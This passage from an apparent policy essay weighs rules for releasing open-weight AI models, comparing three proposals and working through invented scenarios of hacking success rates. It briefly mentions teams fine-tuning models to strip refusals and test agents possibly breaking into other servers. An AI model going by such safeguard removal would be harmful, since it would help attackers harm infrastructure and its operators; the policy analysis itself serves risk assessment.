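Governments can reduce the unfairness by tying duties to what a model can do. For example, any developer whose model passes a certain level of hacking ability would have to guard the weights and monitor tests. To sell access, the developer would also have to show that its filters and account checks work. To publish the weights, it would have to show that modified copies would not be too dangerous. Most models on Hugging Face are far too weak to reach that level and would face none of these duties.

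The cost of testing could still favour large companies. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, that would be 0.4% of the budget for a $500 million model, but a university that had modified such a model cheaply could not afford the tests. A government could pay for them, or exempt modifications that add little dangerous ability.

Even then, a closed developer could sell a model that an open-weight developer could not publish. A rule could limit this advantage by requiring the regulator to reconsider each refusal to allow a release every few months, as defences improve and other models appear.

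### What a release rule could require

A test for release should assume that people will modify the model. Ordinary tests show only the minimum a model can do, since more effort or further training may reveal greater abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights so that they can fine-tune the model, edit it directly or merge it with others. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any major change in training, tools or form of release. By that standard, Moonshot would need to run new tests on K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving Kimi K3 extra post-training.

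Testers also have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Zhang proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers who imitate a hobbyist with $1,000 and a free week may miss what ten specialists could do with $1 million and six months. A regulator worried mainly about hobbyists should still consider the specialists, because they could publish their modified version for everyone to use.

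Even good tests leave doubt about whether a model is safe. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, after extensive testing, Anthropic still could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

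Whether a model can be released may depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must prove that its model is safe, a strict regulator could refuse almost every strong model. If the government must prove that the model is dangerous, some developers will publish models that nobody has been able to assess properly.

A rule can also require a period of limited access. When Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first let selected security companies and other partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai staff helped write. In October someone used GLM-5.3 in the attacks on South Korean banks. The staged release therefore did not prevent misuse, though it may have given some defenders time to prepare.

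Özcan and colleagues suggest verified-access programmes modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers sensitive data under security conditions. Another option is a sandbox, where researchers can work with a model without receiving its weights, which they could leak, as someone did with LLaMA's in 2023.

A regulator should also compare the model with those already available, since a release that adds little ability may do little harm. It would need to run the same tests on each model after putting the same effort into removing its safeguards.

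Someone other than the developer should decide whether to release a model's weights, because the developer stands to gain from publishing them. Özcan and colleagues give an example of how differently companies can judge risk. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That May, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general tests. Such tests do not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for finding out.

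One proposal would have government AI safety institutes play a central role, working with intelligence and biosecurity agencies. A developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument that supports specific safety claims with evidence. An institute might still be too close to the industry, or refuse too many releases for fear of blame. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would help, and American courts might insist on such protections if model weights count as speech.

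### How three proposals differ

The two longer proposals include several options between publishing a model and withholding it. Buytaert makes publication the default and applies his two-part test only when a government wants to block it.

| | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues | *Responsibility follows control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The model's level of risk | Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety | Publication |
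| Burden of proof | The developer assesses the worst modified version | The developer shows that release is safe enough | The government needs clear evidence for a block |
| Main alternatives to a ban | Staged release, vetted access or an API | Verified downloads or a sandbox | Duties on developers, hosts, product builders and users |
| Who decides | Mainly the developer, with outside audits of the strongest models | Developers, under standards set with safety institutes | The government, for a block |

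Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models, whose risk is acceptable even if people maliciously modify them. They restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. The framework sets a lower threshold of dangerous ability for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can still block users.

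The zone also depends on how well society could withstand misuse. This criterion is sensible but hard to apply, because a public release reaches every society at once. Power companies in the developer's own country might be ready for AI-assisted attacks while those in a poorer country are not. A developer that considers only its home country would then release the model too soon.

A voluntary framework also leaves the decision with companies that want to publish. Z.ai's involvement makes the advice more likely to be practical for an open-weight developer, but it also gives outsiders a reason to check how the company classifies its own models.

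Buytaert's test is much harder to meet. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. This excludes fraud and ordinary abuse, so the attacks on South Korean banks would not have justified a block under his test. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had made catastrophic harm much easier, though he expected one to do so eventually.

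His high standard protects useful releases but makes it hard for a government to act on uncertain evidence. If tests cannot settle whether a model would help someone cause a pandemic, his approach would allow publication, while Özcan and colleagues' would restrict it.

### A model that passes one rule and fails the other

Suppose a company has trained a new model in a country that regulates both training and release. It reported the training run, secured the weights, and kept its test agents isolated and monitored. Inspectors find that it complied with the training rules. The company now asks to publish the weights.

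Testers have the model attack a simulated power company. With its trained refusals intact, it succeeds in 1% of attempts. After a skilled team removes the refusals and fine-tunes the model for hacking, it succeeds in 30%. When the same team modifies the best open-weight model already available, that model succeeds in 12%.

A regulator deciding whether to block the release of an open-weight model would need to estimate how many attacks this would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers around the world succeed 6 times a month with the best model they can already download, and that the new model would raise this to 15. Defenders using the new model would stop 3 of those 15, so the release would lead to 6 more successful attacks a month. If no foreign company is likely to publish an equal model for four months, blocking the release would prevent 24 successful attacks.

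A release rule based only on the unmodified model would allow publication at 1%, while one that covered modified copies would probably prohibit full publication for now. Tse and colleagues' framework and Özcan and colleagues' proposal would both allow vetted defenders to use the model on the company's servers, which could preserve part of its defensive value. Under Buytaert's test, the answer would depend on whether the attacks could cause catastrophic harm and whether a four-month delay counts as a meaningful reduction in danger.

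### If an equal model is already public abroad

The case for regulating release more strictly than training is weaker if a foreign company has already published an equally capable model. Attackers and defenders can both download that model, so releasing the domestic one would change little for either. Blocking the release would prevent almost no attacks, but the company would lose business and users would have one fewer supplier to choose from.

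Restricting the release would then not meaningfully reduce the danger, so Buytaert's second condition for blocking it would not be met. A regulator that compares new models with those already available would probably approve it too. A regulator with an absolute limit would still refuse, perhaps to support negotiations for a common limit with other countries, but would gain little immediate safety.

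Two models with the same test score may still pose different risks. Suppose the foreign model needs a large server but the domestic one runs on a desktop computer, so releasing the domestic model raises attempted attacks from 50 to 80 a month. At a 30% success rate, successful attacks would rise from 15 to 24, before counting any extra help to defenders. The regulator should compare running costs as well as abilities, and should not rely on the domestic company to choose the foreign model for comparison, since the company benefits from finding an equal.

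The effect of a domestic restriction also depends on whether and when the foreign company publishes its model. If it will publish in a month, blocking the domestic release prevents about 6 attacks instead of 24. If it keeps its model closed, the restriction can still work as long as nobody else publishes an equally capable one.

The foreign release weakens the case for the training rule much less. Guarding this model's weights is less important, because a thief could download the foreign model instead. But the company's agents could still break into another company's servers during a test, and its next model may be stronger than anything available to the public.
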